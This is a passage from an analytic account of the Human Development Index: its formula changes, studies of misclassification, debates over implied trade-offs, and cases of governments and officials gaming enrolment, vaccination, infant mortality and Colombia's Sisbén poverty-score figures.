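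| 1999 | As in 1995 | Logarithm, with a ceiling at $40,000 | As in 1995 |

The index discounted income severely between 1991 and 1998. Under the 1994 rule, a country whose income rose from $5,120 to $10,000 got credit for only about $140 of the extra $4,880. In 1999 the index returned to logarithms, which gave middle-income countries more credit for growth.

Fixed goalposts solved the problem that Kelley had found in Sierra Leone, and they made scores easier to compare over time as long as the rest of the formula stayed the same. The 1995 change to school enrolment was less clearly an improvement. UNDP made it because many countries lacked figures on years of schooling, but enrolment is an input, the kind of measure that Morris had avoided.

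### Classes that came to matter

From the start, UNDP classed countries with an index below 0.5 as "low", those from 0.5 up to 0.8 as "medium", and the rest as "high". In 1990 the three classes held 44, 40 and 46 countries. Kelley noted that UNDP gave no reason for the cut-offs beyond what the roughly equal class sizes might suggest. In 1991 UNDP itself warned that there was "some way to go" before anyone could confidently base key policy decisions on the index (quoted in Sagar and Najam, 1998).

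People used the index for decisions anyway. *Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error* (Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer, 2011) collects examples. From 2001 the drug company Merck offered discounts of up to 90 percent to countries in the "low" class and 75 percent to those in "medium". The Irish government directed its aid particularly towards "low" countries. One proposal for a climate treaty would have tied each country's duty to cut emissions to its score. Between 2001 and 2006, countries in the "low" class received on average 3.4 times as much official aid per head as those in "medium". Wolff and colleagues describe this only as a correlation, and they knew of no aid agency that formally used the index alone to divide its money.

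The rankings also affected national prestige. When Canada lost first place in 2001, a national newspaper announced "We're not No. 1!" and noted how often the prime minister had cited the ranking. In 1998 an Indian newspaper reported that Pakistan had overtaken India, ranking 138th to India's 139th. Both countries had ranked about twenty places higher a year earlier, though life expectancy and literacy do not change nearly that fast.

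Wolff and colleagues studied how reliable such rankings and classes were. They examined three sources of error across 99 countries from 1990 to 2006.

Agencies often revise old statistics. In 2000, UNDP gave Portugal an index of 0.73 for 1975, below Venezuela's. By 2006 it had revised Portugal's 1975 figure to 0.79, well above Venezuela's. Wolff and colleagues recalculated each year's scores from the latest data, using the formula that applied at the time, and compared them with the scores UNDP had originally published. The standard deviation of the error averaged 0.026 and ranged from 0.004 for the United States to 0.069 for Syria. They then calculated the chance that each country was in the wrong class. For Mauritius, which scored 0.80 in 2006, that chance was 50 percent. Added up over all the countries, these chances gave an expected 10.4 misclassified countries, or 11 percent.

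Changes of formula had a larger effect. Wolff and colleagues applied the 1990, 1995 and 1999 formulas to the same data and found a typical difference of 0.072, enough to misclassify 21 percent of countries. It is debatable whether this counts as error, because a new formula usually reflects a new opinion about how to measure development, not a factual mistake, so anyone who accepts the 1999 formula can disregard the 21 percent.

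The largest figure comes from the cut-offs, which UNDP left at 0.5 and 0.8 when it changed the formula. In 1990 Morocco and Egypt were on either side of 0.5. The 1999 formula gives them 0.54 and 0.56 for the same year, so a cut-off that still separated them would be at 0.55. The same reasoning moves the upper cut-off from 0.8 to 0.70. By that standard, 34 percent of all countries and 45 percent of developing countries were in the wrong class in 2006. These percentages depend on how the cut-offs are redrawn. A referee of the article suggested keeping as many countries as possible in their old classes, which would put the cut-offs at 0.62 and 0.76.

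To test the rankings, Wolff and colleagues simulated the 2006 table 10,000 times, combining the errors from revised data and changed formulas. A country's simulated place differed from its published one by nine places on average, and the 95 percent range was about 21 places in one direction and 20 in the other. Changes of formula produced about 86 percent of the combined variance, so bad data alone would move countries much less, which may help explain why McGillivray and White had judged the index robust to measurement error. Even so, a one-place difference between India and Pakistan is too small to be meaningful.

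### The peaks at 0.5 and 0.8

Wolff and colleagues also noticed that the scores of developing countries were distributed fairly evenly in 1990 and 1991. By 2005 and 2006 the same countries' scores had formed two sharp peaks, around the cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8. The Royal Economic Society's *The Questionable Reliability Of International Statistics* (2011) repeats their warning that a government might manipulate its figures once it realised that 0.49 could be worth more than 0.51.

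The peaks are a reason for suspicion, but weak evidence of manipulation. Wolff and colleagues did not investigate what caused them, and at least part of the change has innocent explanations. The fixed goalposts narrowed the spread of scores. A life expectancy of 42 years scored 0 on that component in 1990 but 0.28 after 1994, while 78 years fell from 1 to 0.88. Countries also developed at different speeds over those fifteen years. Neither explanation obviously accounts for peaks at both cut-offs, though their location could be a coincidence.

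It also matters whether countries cluster just below or just above a threshold. Access to cheap drugs and Irish aid gives countries a reason to score just below 0.5, while national pride gives them a reason to score just above it. If they manipulate their scores for money, too many countries should fall slightly below the threshold and too few slightly above it. Peaks "around" 0.5 and 0.8 don't distinguish between these motives.

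Under the 1999 formula, a government that wanted to lower its score from 0.51 to 0.49 by falsifying one figure would have had to understate literacy by nine percentage points, life expectancy by 3.6 years, or income by 30 percent. Cheating on that scale would have been hard, especially since UNDP took most of its data from international agencies such as the World Bank and UNESCO. A country already near 0.50, the line for the "low" class, would have needed only a small change. Uganda scored 0.502 in 2006, and a literacy rate one percentage point lower would have put it in that class. But Uganda's school enrolment figures had a typical revision of 10.7 percentage points, which moves the index by about 0.012, or six times the distance to the line, so honest corrections could easily have had the same effect.

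Wolff and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the errors in the health, schooling and income figures. The errors should be correlated if governments had been distorting all three in the same direction and later revisions had corrected them. This counts against crude, coordinated falsification, but a government could have altered just one component, and undetected false figures might never have been revised.

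A better test would compare the official figures with independent household surveys to see whether the two disagree more for countries close to a cut-off, and whether this happens only after the classes began to affect prices and aid. Without such a test, the study shows that governments had a motive and that the data were imprecise enough to hide small changes, but not that anyone made them.

Wolff and colleagues urged UNDP to abolish the three classes. UNDP responded that it had since revised its methods and that the new classification was robust. The revisions included replacing the simple average with a geometric mean.

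## The 2010 formula and the dispute over weights

Since 2010 UNDP has combined the three components using their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) instead of a simple average. It made the change so that high income could no longer fully make up for poor health or schooling. Critics soon calculated the values that the new formula implied for a year of life in rich and poor countries, and thought they were worse than those implied by the old one.

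### From adding to multiplying

With an arithmetic mean, a rise of 0.1 in one component always cancels out a fall of 0.1 in another, however low the falling component already is. Economists call this perfect substitution. For example, a country that scores 0.6 on each of health, schooling and income has the same average as one that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The only limit is that no component can rise above 1.

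The geometric mean responds to percentage changes. If one component halves, another has to double to compensate. The even country in the example still scores 0.6, but the uneven one scores 0.545.

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out the current formula and apply it to Benin. Expected years of schooling are the years a child starting school can expect to complete if enrolment rates stay the same. Average years of schooling are the years adults have already completed.

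| | Minimum | Maximum | Benin in 2023 | Benin's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | 60.8 years | 0.628 |
| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 | 10.4 | 0.578 |
| Average years of schooling | 0 | 15 | 3.2 | 0.213 |
| Income per head | $100 | $75,000 | $3,806 | 0.550 |

As before, each index is the distance from the minimum divided by the distance between the goalposts, and income enters as a logarithm. The education index is the average of the two schooling indices, which for Benin is 0.396. The two ways of combining the three components then give:

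- Geometric mean: cube root of (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550) = 0.515
- Arithmetic mean: (0.628 + 0.396 + 0.550) ÷ 3 = 0.525

Benin's uneven scores lower its index by only about 0.01, but the penalty for unevenness can change the order of countries. UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025) ranks Djibouti two places below Benin, with 0.513. People in Djibouti live five years longer and have a much higher average income, but the country's education index is only 0.31. An arithmetic mean would give Djibouti 0.547 and put it well ahead of Benin.

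Income above $75,000 adds nothing to a country's score. Nine countries were over that ceiling in 2023, including Norway, Qatar and Singapore.

UNDP still allows perfect substitution between the two schooling figures. It argues that many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are very eager to get all children into school. This exception helps Benin a good deal, since its score would fall to 0.495 if UNDP used a geometric mean here too.

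The formula appears to be unchanged in the latest edition. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, published on December 1, 2026, introduces a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories and a pilot index of planetary hazards, both alongside the Human Development Index. The press release, *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, still describes the main index as a measure of health, education and income and announces no new formula.

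UNDP also kept its classes of countries, despite the earlier advice to abolish them. Since 2014 there have been four, with fixed cut-offs at 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80. The Indian news site Makhana Mornings reported in *India's Human Development Index hits 0.700, rank unchanged* (2026) that India's score rose from 0.699 to 0.700 in 2025, which moved it into the "high" class for the first time, while its rank stayed at 127. This change of 0.001 is far smaller than the revisions Wolff and colleagues found in older scores.

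### The income that offsets a lost year

Any index that combines income with life expectancy puts an implicit price on a year of life. That price is the trade-off rate between the two: the extra income per head that keeps the index constant when life expectancy falls by a year. With *L* for life expectancy and *G* for income per head, it follows from the formula in four steps:

- The health index is (*L* − 20) ÷ 65. A small fall in life expectancy therefore lowers it by the fraction (fall in *L*) ÷ (*L* − 20).
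- The income index is ln(*G* ÷ 100) ÷ ln(750). A small rise in income raises it by the fraction (rise in *G*) ÷ (*G* × ln(*G* ÷ 100)).
- In a geometric mean, the two changes cancel out when these fractions are equal.
- The trade-off rate is therefore *G* × ln(*G* ÷ 100) ÷ (*L* − 20) dollars per year of life.

For Benin this is 3,806 × 3.639 ÷ 40.8, or $339 a year. The rate is exact only for very small changes. If Benin lost a full year of life expectancy, its health index would fall by about 2.5 percent, and its income would have to rise by $364 to make up for it.

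The table gives the exact amounts for a full year, using UNDP's figures for 2023. The last row uses the same goalposts with an arithmetic mean.

| | South Sudan | Benin | Nigeria | Germany | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $688 | $3,806 | $5,569 | $64,053 | $112,710 |
| Life expectancy | 57.6 | 60.8 | 54.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| Fall in the index if a year is lost | 0.0035 | 0.0042 | 0.0055 | 0.0052 | 0.0051 |
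| Extra income that offsets it | $37 | $364 | $710 | $7,230 | no amount |
| The same as a share of income | 5.4% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 11.3% | no amount |
| Extra income, arithmetic mean | $74 | $408 | $597 | $6,870 | no amount |

Norway is above the income ceiling, so extra income can't raise its score. In the other countries, under the arithmetic mean, a 10.7 percent rise in income offsets the loss of one year of life expectancy. Because the index uses the logarithm of income, that rule already put a much higher price on a year of life in rich countries than in poor ones. The geometric mean widens the gap between Benin and Germany only a little, from about 17 times to 20 times, but it halves the price in South Sudan.

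### Fifty-one cents in Zimbabwe

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's development research group, calculated these prices for the first index that used the geometric mean. In the index, a year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe was worth $0.51 of income per head. A policy that cut life expectancy there by a year but raised average income by 52 cents would therefore raise the country's score.

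The next lowest price was $5.51, in Liberia, and in the richest countries it was about $9,000. The highest price was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest. The switch to a geometric mean had lowered the price of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

Zimbabwe's figure is less shocking given how close its income was to UNDP's minimum. The minimum was then $163 and Zimbabwe's income was $176, which gave it an income index of about 0.01, so even one extra dollar raised the index by a large percentage. Using $163 instead of $100 as the minimum in the trade-off formula, with Zimbabwe's life expectancy of 47, gives a price of 50 cents, close to Ravallion's figure. With the current minimum of $100, the price would be about $3.70. Ravallion noted that other goalposts would have made the prices less sensitive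 to the change of average.

The low income index also meant that better health could hardly raise Zimbabwe's score. According to a World Bank blog post, the country would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which ranked second to last.

No country is now as close to the minimum income as Zimbabwe was, but Ravallion's broader concern also applies to less extreme cases. He warned that a poor country whose health system collapsed could still raise its score with modest economic growth. In Benin, about three years of 3 percent growth would offset the loss of a year of life expectancy. With an arithmetic mean, it would take nearly three and a half years, so the choice of average is not the main reason growth can offset the loss.

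By contrast, Ravallion (2010) argued in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that the index overvalued schooling, counting a further year at many times the extra income it brings. The current formula still values schooling highly. In Benin, one more year of average adult schooling would raise the index as much as a 36 percent rise in income. If that year raised earnings by 10 percent, the index would be valuing it at more than three times the extra income.

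UNDP could reasonably answer that people value schooling for more than the income it brings, which was the reason for measuring it separately. But that doesn't explain the trade-off between schooling and health. In Benin, one more year of average schooling raises the index as much as 3.4 more years of life expectancy. UNDP has never argued for that rate, which is a by-product of the goalposts, the equal weights and Benin's low starting point in education.

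### UNDP's reply

Francisco Rodríguez, who was head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, replied that critics were misreading the prices. He described the index as a measure of capabilities, in Sen's sense, not of how satisfied people are or how good a society is. On his reading, the $9,000 reflects how little extra income adds to what people in a rich country can do, not a higher value placed on their lives. It therefore takes a great deal of extra income to match what another year of life adds.

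He also defended the geometric mean with the example of a country hit by an HIV epidemic. Such a country should presumably put more effort into health than before, but the arithmetic mean gives a year of life the same weight however short lives have become, whereas the geometric mean gives it more weight as life expectancy falls. In Nigeria, for example, which has the lowest life expectancy in UNDP's table, losing a year lowers the index by 0.0055, more than in Germany.

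In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion argued that Rodríguez contradicted himself by denying that the prices were relevant while criticising the old formula for its perfect substitution. That criticism is itself a claim about trade-offs, in Ravallion's view. He added that the logarithm of income could not explain everything, because the weight on life expectancy itself had fallen in poor countries.

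The 2023 figures partly support both of them. Most of the difference between Benin and Germany comes from the logarithm, as Rodríguez argued. But losing a year of life expectancy lowers South Sudan's index by only 0.0035, compared with 0.0051 under an arithmetic mean. The declining value of a dollar can't explain this smaller fall, which is measured in index points. The fall is smaller because the geometric mean multiplies health by two other components that are very low in South Sudan. Under this formula, health counts for more where it is the weakest component, as in Nigeria, and for less where income and schooling are weaker.

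Rodríguez and Ravallion also disagreed about how much the new formula lowered scores in sub-Saharan Africa. Rodríguez calculated that the region's average score was 62.3 percent of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1 percent under the old one. Ravallion replied that scores fell sizeably for the countries with the lowest scores, many of which are in the region. Both claims can be true, because large drops in a few countries can have little effect on the regional average.

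### Two proposals for a different formula

Ravallion preferred an index that the economist Satya Chakravarty had proposed in 2003 over a return to perfect substitution. Chakravarty's index gives each component diminishing returns and then adds the results. If UNDP took the square root of each component before averaging, for instance, a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 would add more than a rise from 0.8 to 0.9, so a country would gain most by improving its weakest component. But because the formula adds the components, an extra year of life expectancy would contribute the same amount whatever the country's income.

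Rodríguez objected that Ravallion gave no ethical reason for dropping the logarithm, the index's special treatment of income, from his version. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but rank countries less sensibly. He traced both faults to particular assumptions behind the formulas and showed how to build an index without them.

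This result is a problem for anyone who judges an index by whether its ranking looks right, because a formula can put countries in a plausible order while implying prices that few people would accept. Most readers see only the order, but a government that used the index to choose between a clinic and a road would be relying on the prices.

The economist Sudhir Anand, who had worked on the theory of the index with Sen, wanted to return to the arithmetic mean. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) starts from an ethical principle, the "universality of life claims". An extra year of life added the same number of index points in every country under the old formula, but the new one adds more where people are richer or better schooled. Anand thought this was contrary to the whole idea of human development.

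He also used one of UNDP's arguments against it. UNDP had said in 2010 that changes in any of the three dimensions should not "go unnoticed". Anand imagined a country that scores 0.5 on health, 0.4 on schooling and 0 on income. If its health score rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at 0. His last objection was that nobody can split a geometric mean into contributions from each dimension. With an arithmetic mean, one can say that health contributes 40 percent of Benin's score, education 25 percent and income 35 percent.

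The example with a zero is less of a practical worry now, since even South Sudan's income is almost seven times the minimum. His ethical argument is stronger, but it applies only to values measured in index points. In dollars, the arithmetic mean also gave a year of life very different values, $408 in Benin and $6,870 in Germany. Returning to it would also restore perfect substitution, and Djibouti would again overtake Benin despite a much lower education score. Chakravarty's approach avoids perfect substitution and still gives a year of life a value that doesn't depend on income. But it doesn't treat people equally either, because a year counts for less where people already live long.

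### What the new average does to the incentive to cheat

These arguments were about how to value health, schooling and income, and UNDP did not adopt the geometric mean to prevent gaming. But the change does affect how much a country could raise its score by reporting a false figure. If Benin exaggerated one of its three components by 0.1, its score would rise by 0.033 under an arithmetic mean, whichever component it chose. Under a geometric mean, its score would rise by 0.026 if it chose health, its strongest component, and by 0.040 if it chose education, its weakest.

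The geometric mean therefore rewards a country less for exaggerating its strong components and more for exaggerating its weak ones. The same is true of any composite built this way, including one that ranks AI models. Whether this reduces gaming depends on which figures are easiest to falsify. If a poor country's weakest component also has the least reliable data, the geometric mean makes gaming more rewarding.

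In Benin, one more year of expected schooling would raise the country's HDI score as much as 2.9 more years of life expectancy. Expected schooling depends on enrolment, which is an input rather than a result.

### Thirty-one indicators and no headline number

The United Nations returned to the problem in May 2025, when Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to recommend a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. The economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig led the group. Its report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators in four parts.

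| Part of the dashboard | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, women's earnings relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, environmental assets |

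Nearly half the indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect them. Others need surveys that many countries do not run regularly. Several figures are typically two to four years out of date.

Like Morris in the 1970s, the group wanted to measure results, so it left out what it called enablers, such as research and technological capacity. For education, it chose the share of children and young people who reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics, whereas the Human Development Index counts years in school. It also measured how many people have computer skills.

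Test results are a better proxy for learning than years of schooling, but they bring back the risk that teachers will drill pupils for the test or give them the answers, as the teacher in South Carolina did.

The group recommended that the UN also develop a small number of headline figures that combine several dimensions. It argued that when some indicators improve and others get worse, a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall. It also saw GDP's narrowness as part of its strength, since a single figure is easy to communicate and to compare across countries and years. A good headline figure could focus public debate and make governments more accountable. People the group consulted had warned that too much complexity might leave GDP as the default measure.

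Haq had persuaded Sen with much the same argument in 1989. The difference is that the group's members, despite long discussions, could not agree on a headline figure. They described two possibilities:

- The simpler one starts from household income per head and adjusts it for inequality. A country that is more equal than a fixed reference level gets a higher figure, and a less equal country gets a lower one.
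- The broader one makes the same adjustment and then lowers the figure further if health, environmental quality or another chosen dimension falls short of a benchmark.

The members had agreed on what to count, but a headline figure also requires agreement on how much weight to give each item. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP called the equal weights of the Human Development Index transparent but "essentially arbitrary". In its view, using a statistical procedure to choose the weights hides the value judgements without removing them. Asking experts makes the judgements explicit, but the weights then depend on which experts are asked.

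For its broader option, the group favoured weights based on people's own preferences. Researchers could ask people what they would give up for better health, for example, or infer it from how satisfied they are with their lives. This would at least replace accidental trade-offs with rates that someone had tried to justify. Usable estimates exist for life expectancy, but not yet for some of the other dimensions.

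Basing the weights on people's preferences would not settle the dispute over poor countries, however. As Ravallion pointed out, rich people can afford to pay more to live longer, and usually do. An index based on willingness to pay could therefore again put a lower price on a year of life in Benin than in Germany, but now deliberately. Whether a measure of progress should accept that inequality is an ethical question, which Ravallion did not claim to have answered.

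A dashboard is most useful when people want to know what is wrong in a country and what to do about it. Benin's average of 3.2 years of schooling is more useful to an education minister than its overall score of 0.515. But a headline figure has the advantage that people can criticize its weights, as Ravallion and Anand did. UNDP has always published the two together, but most of the pressure will probably still fall on the headline figure.

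Governments would have a reason to game a dashboard too if international organisations used it to classify countries and decide who gets cheap loans, as the group recommends. The group also asks universities and civil society to do their own analysis of subjects such as human rights and inequality, where governments may have a conflict of interest. A lender with 31 figures would still have to decide how much each one matters. If it kept those weights secret, governments would find it harder to aim at them, but nobody outside could check them as Ravallion checked UNDP's.

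## Health, schooling and poverty figures that decide who gets money

Since the 1990s, many governments and aid donors have allocated money according to reported school enrolment, vaccinations or household poverty. Researchers checked some of those reports against household surveys from the same years and found that health and schooling figures were no safer from gaming than income figures. In Colombia, a poverty score based on about two dozen questions became unreliable soon after local officials learned its formula.

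### Kenya's enrolment after 2003

In 2003 Kenya abolished fees in government primary schools. The central government replaced the fees with a grant for each pupil, so a school that reported more pupils received more money.

Education ministries get their enrolment figures from school officials. Household surveys ask a sample of families which of their children go to school, and nobody's budget depends on the answers. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) compared the two sources using 46 surveys from 21 African countries. The table gives the share of primary-age children in primary school for some of the periods studied. The last column is the official change minus the survey change.

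| Country and period | Fees ended | Official figure | Survey figure | Difference in growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 1998 to 2003 | 2003 | 56.4% to 74.2% | 82.3% to 78.7% | 21.4 points |
| Kenya, 2003 to 2008 | 2003 | 74.2% to 82.0% | 78.7% to 78.7% | 7.8 points |
| Rwanda, 2005 to 2010 | 2003 | 81.9% to 98.7% | 85.4% to 87.3% | 15 points |
| Tanzania, 1999 to 2004 | 2001 | 49.3% to 86.2% | 35.0% to 73.1% | −1.2 points |
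| Lesotho, 2004 to 2009 | 2000 | 73.9% to 71.9% | 80.9% to 88.8% | −9.9 points |

Kenya's official enrolment rate rose by 25.6 percentage points in ten years, while the rate measured by surveys fell by 3.6. Official enrolment grew faster than survey enrolment in 15 of the 21 African periods, by 3.1 points on average. Outside Africa, it grew slightly more slowly. According to the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, the gap between the two sources was 2.4 points before countries abolished school fees and grew by roughly 10 points afterwards. That estimate is based on only 21 periods in 14 countries, and the increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points.

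In Kenya, the official rate was 26 points below the survey rate in 1998 and only three points above it in 2008. Part of the rise may therefore have come from schools that had ignored the ministry's forms and began returning them once the forms brought in money. This would exaggerate growth even if no school invented pupils. More schools returning forms can't explain the gap in Rwanda, where the official rate ended 11 points above the survey rate.

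Private schools don't explain the difference either. *Can free provision reduce demand for public services?* (2014), a study of Kenyan household surveys, found that enrolment in the free schools stagnated after 2003 while fee-charging private schools grew quickly.

The ministry's system may have missed some of the informal private schools. But the official count would then leave out the pupils that *Can free provision reduce demand for public services?* found there, and so would understate growth rather than overstate it.

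Tanzania, by contrast, shows that a jump in official enrolment can be real. School fees ended there in 2001, and both the official figures and the survey recorded a rise of nearly 40 points, although the official level was still 13 points higher than the survey's. In Lesotho, the official figures missed an improvement that the survey found.

Sandefur and Glassman think that in education, schools misled their own governments with inflated figures. A minister who used those figures to plan budgets may have believed them.

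### Pupils on the register and pupils who learn

Official enrolment and survey attendance differ partly because they count different things, so enrolment can exceed attendance even when every school reports honestly. A working group at the Center for Global Development points out that a registered child may not attend, or may be registered at two schools. Surveys that record attendance over a short period also miss children who are ill or away for seasonal work. These differences don't explain why the gap widened when funding changed, unless free places attracted many children who registered and then seldom came.

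A grant per registered pupil pays a school the same whether a child comes every day or once a month, and whether or not the child learns to read. If a class with one teacher grows from 40 pupils to 60, enrolment rises by half and each child gets a third less of the teacher's time.

Average test scores can fall even if no child learns less. Suppose a school has 80 pupils who average 60 marks, and 20 children join who had missed school because their parents couldn't pay. If the newcomers average 40, the school's average drops to 56, even though they may be learning more than they did at home. A minister would need to follow the same children over time to know whether teaching had got worse.

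*Access, Sorting, and Achievement* (Lucas and Mbiti, 2012) studies the short-run effects of Kenya's reform. Batten Magazine's *A culture of mistrust*, which describes Mbiti's research, reports that test scores fell only minimally, although the media had predicted large declines. It took test results to find this out, because the enrolment rate would have looked the same if learning had collapsed.

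### Twenty dollars for each extra child

Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, began a reward scheme in 2000. It paid a government $20 for each additional child, above an agreed baseline, who received the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3). Gavi calculated the payments from the governments' own health records.

In a 2008 article in *The Lancet*, Lim, Stein and colleagues compared official DTP3 vaccination coverage with surveys in 193 countries. Official coverage had risen from 81 to 90 percent since Gavi's launch in 1999, according to the University of Washington. The surveys supported a rise of only 4.9 points, elEconomista reported. According to *As far as you can throw them* (2008), a Halls of Macadamia blog post about the study, 39 of the 51 eligible countries had over-reported, and Gavi had paid out $290 million,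 nearly double what it should have.

The official figures exaggerated the gains, but vaccination did increase. Lim admitted that the researchers didn't know exactly why the figures differed so much, and some countries had reported too few vaccinations. GAVI replied that the study had found no misuse of its money and that its payments had led to more vaccinated children. The World Health Organization and UNICEF stood by their own coverage estimates. GAVI nevertheless froze its reward payments, according to Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008).

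The $20 reward applied only to DTP3, so a comparison with measles vaccination helps separate the effect of the payments from careless record-keeping, which should make both vaccines' official figures drift from the surveys. Using 91 surveys from 41 African countries, Sandefur and Glassman found that after 2000 official DTP3 coverage grew 4.6 percent more than survey coverage. The discrepancy grew 2.3 percent more for DTP3 than for measles, which is half the first estimate but better evidence that the payments mattered.

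Sandefur and Glassman think that here, unlike in the Kenyan schools, governments were misreporting to foreign donors. But staff in clinics and district offices also had targets to meet, and the totals don't show at which level the extra children entered the count.

### How far to trust the surveys

Surveys can be wrong too. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists several that gave conflicting results for the same country within a few years. The table uses the paper's figures for DTP3 coverage in Nigeria among children aged 12 to 23 months.

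| Survey | Vaccination card | Family's account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic and Health Survey, 2008 | 20% | 15% | 35% |
| Expanded Programme on Immunization, 2010 | 25% | 43% | 68% |
| UNICEF cluster survey, 2011 | 26% | 18% | 45% |
| Demographic and Health Survey, 2013 | 22% | 16% | 38% |

Coverage is unlikely to have doubled in two years and then fallen back. The share of children with a card proving the third dose stayed between 20 and 26 percent, so nearly all the disagreement comes from what families remembered. A donor who wanted to check reported vaccinations would benefit from looking at the cards separately, though this would miss vaccinated children whose families had lost their cards.

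The Center for Global Development suggested that the truth usually lies between the surveys and the official records, which seems a sensible guess about levels. The true level matters less for detecting gaming, because a survey that is always five points too low still shows whether the official figures began to diverge from it after the payments started. The survey's errors are a problem only if they change at the same time.

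Surveys are also too small to replace official records. In Tanzania, the routine agricultural reporting system covers about 10,000 villages every year, while a detailed national survey visits about 250 every two years. A ministry can't use 250 villages to decide how much each school or clinic should get, but it can use them to find districts whose reports are implausible. Sandefur and Glassman propose surveys with larger samples for that purpose.

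A survey stays independent only while respondents believe that nothing depends on their answers. In Indonesia, officials added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census used to target benefits. Families then reported 16 percent fewer of these televisions in a follow-up survey, apparently to seem poorer.

### Infant deaths in Cuba

Enrolment and vaccination are both inputs, and Morris had argued for measuring results, such as infant deaths. A long dispute over Cuba is about whether officials can distort those figures too. Cuba reports very low infant mortality for its income. The rate counts only babies who are born alive and die before their first birthday, so it leaves out deaths shortly before birth.

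Critics, including the economists Gilbert Berdine, Vincent Geloso and Benjamin Powell, argue that Cuban doctors, under pressure to meet infant mortality targets, record some deaths just after birth as late fetal deaths. They point to Cuba's unusually high number of late fetal deaths compared with deaths in the first week of life. They also say that doctors press women with risky pregnancies to have abortions. Defenders reply that Cuba monitors pregnancies closely and that screening prevents many births of babies who would soon have died. They add that Cuba's infant mortality rate would still be low for the region after a correction.

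Adding late fetal deaths and first-week deaths together gives a partial check. Suppose a country has six of each per thousand births. If doctors record three of the first-week deaths as late fetal deaths, reported infant mortality falls by three but the total is still 12. A low total would support the defenders on misrecording, but it wouldn't settle the complaint about abortions, which reduce both kinds of death.

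### Income is no harder to distort

Growth in real income depends on the inflation rate, which is politically sensitive and complicated to calculate. In Tanzania, official prices rose by 5.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2007, but prices from household surveys rose by 9.8 percent. When Sandefur and Glassman used the survey prices, measured growth in income per head fell from 4.2 percent a year to 1.8 percent. The gap may not be due to manipulation, since official price indices mostly cover towns.

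Overstated growth would raise the Human Development Index about as much as inflated enrolment. Over seven years, the difference between Tanzania's growth rates makes income per head 18 percent too high, which adds 0.025 to the income component under the current formula. If a country with eight years of primary school overstates enrolment by ten percentage points in each of those school years, expected schooling rises by 0.8 years, which adds 0.022 to the education component.

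How easily someone can distort a figure seems to depend more on who records it, what they gain and whether anyone checks than on whether it measures money, health or schooling, so neither GNP nor the HDI is clearly safer.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s Colombia began to direct more of its social spending to poor households. Officials couldn't easily verify incomes, so the government used a system called Sisbén to score each family's living conditions from 0, for the poorest, to 100. Families in towns needed a score of 47 or less to get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits.

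The formula appears in full in Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*. It adds points for education and employment (at most 30.6), housing (24.4), household composition and income (27.6), and utilities (17.4). This is how it would score one invented family:

| Part of the score | The family's answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Education and employment | Main earner finished primary school; four to five years' schooling on average; self-employed without social security | 6.44 |
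| Housing | Brick walls, zinc roof without a ceiling, cement floor, one to three basic appliances | 17.35 |
| Household and income | Some children, about half the family employed, one room for every two people, income per head of 0.4 minimum wages | 7.00 |
| Utilities | Piped water, toilet connected to a sewer, rubbish collection | 17.36 |
| **Total** | | **48.15** |

The family misses the cut-off by 1.15 points. If it reported an income of 0.3 minimum wages per head, it would score 46.80 and qualify. It would also qualify if it hid its appliances (46.01), if someone recorded its walls as adobe instead of brick (46.70), or if the main earner claimed not to have finished primary school (46.33).

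The large number of components, then, gave people near the cut-off more ways to cheat, but it gave some protection against cheating by people further away. Income could change a score by at most 13.7 points, so a family with a score of 70 would have had to falsify several answers. If income alone had decided eligibility, one false answer would have been enough for anyone.

Local governments interviewed families and entered the answers into a program that the central government supplied. At first many people thought an interview was enough to get benefits, so mayors could win support by interviewing more families. Interviews surged before the elections of 1994 to 1997. Some time after July 1997 the central government explained the formula to local officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

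From 1998, the number of families dropped sharply just above the cut-off score of 47. Camacho and Conover estimate that the drop was at least ten times as large in 1998 as in any earlier year, and that it had nearly doubled again by 2001. One municipality recorded interviews on a single day with about 45,000 people who lived in different neighbourhoods but all had the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and a score of 31. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent fell below the cut-off, compared with half of the people in a national survey.

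Camacho and Conover recalculated each score from the recorded answers, and most matched. Cheaters had generally changed the answers and let the program compute the score, so checking the arithmetic would not catch them. The cheating was clumsier in a few places, some of which had total scores of zero and others whole numbers that the formula could not produce.

### Telling cheating from poverty

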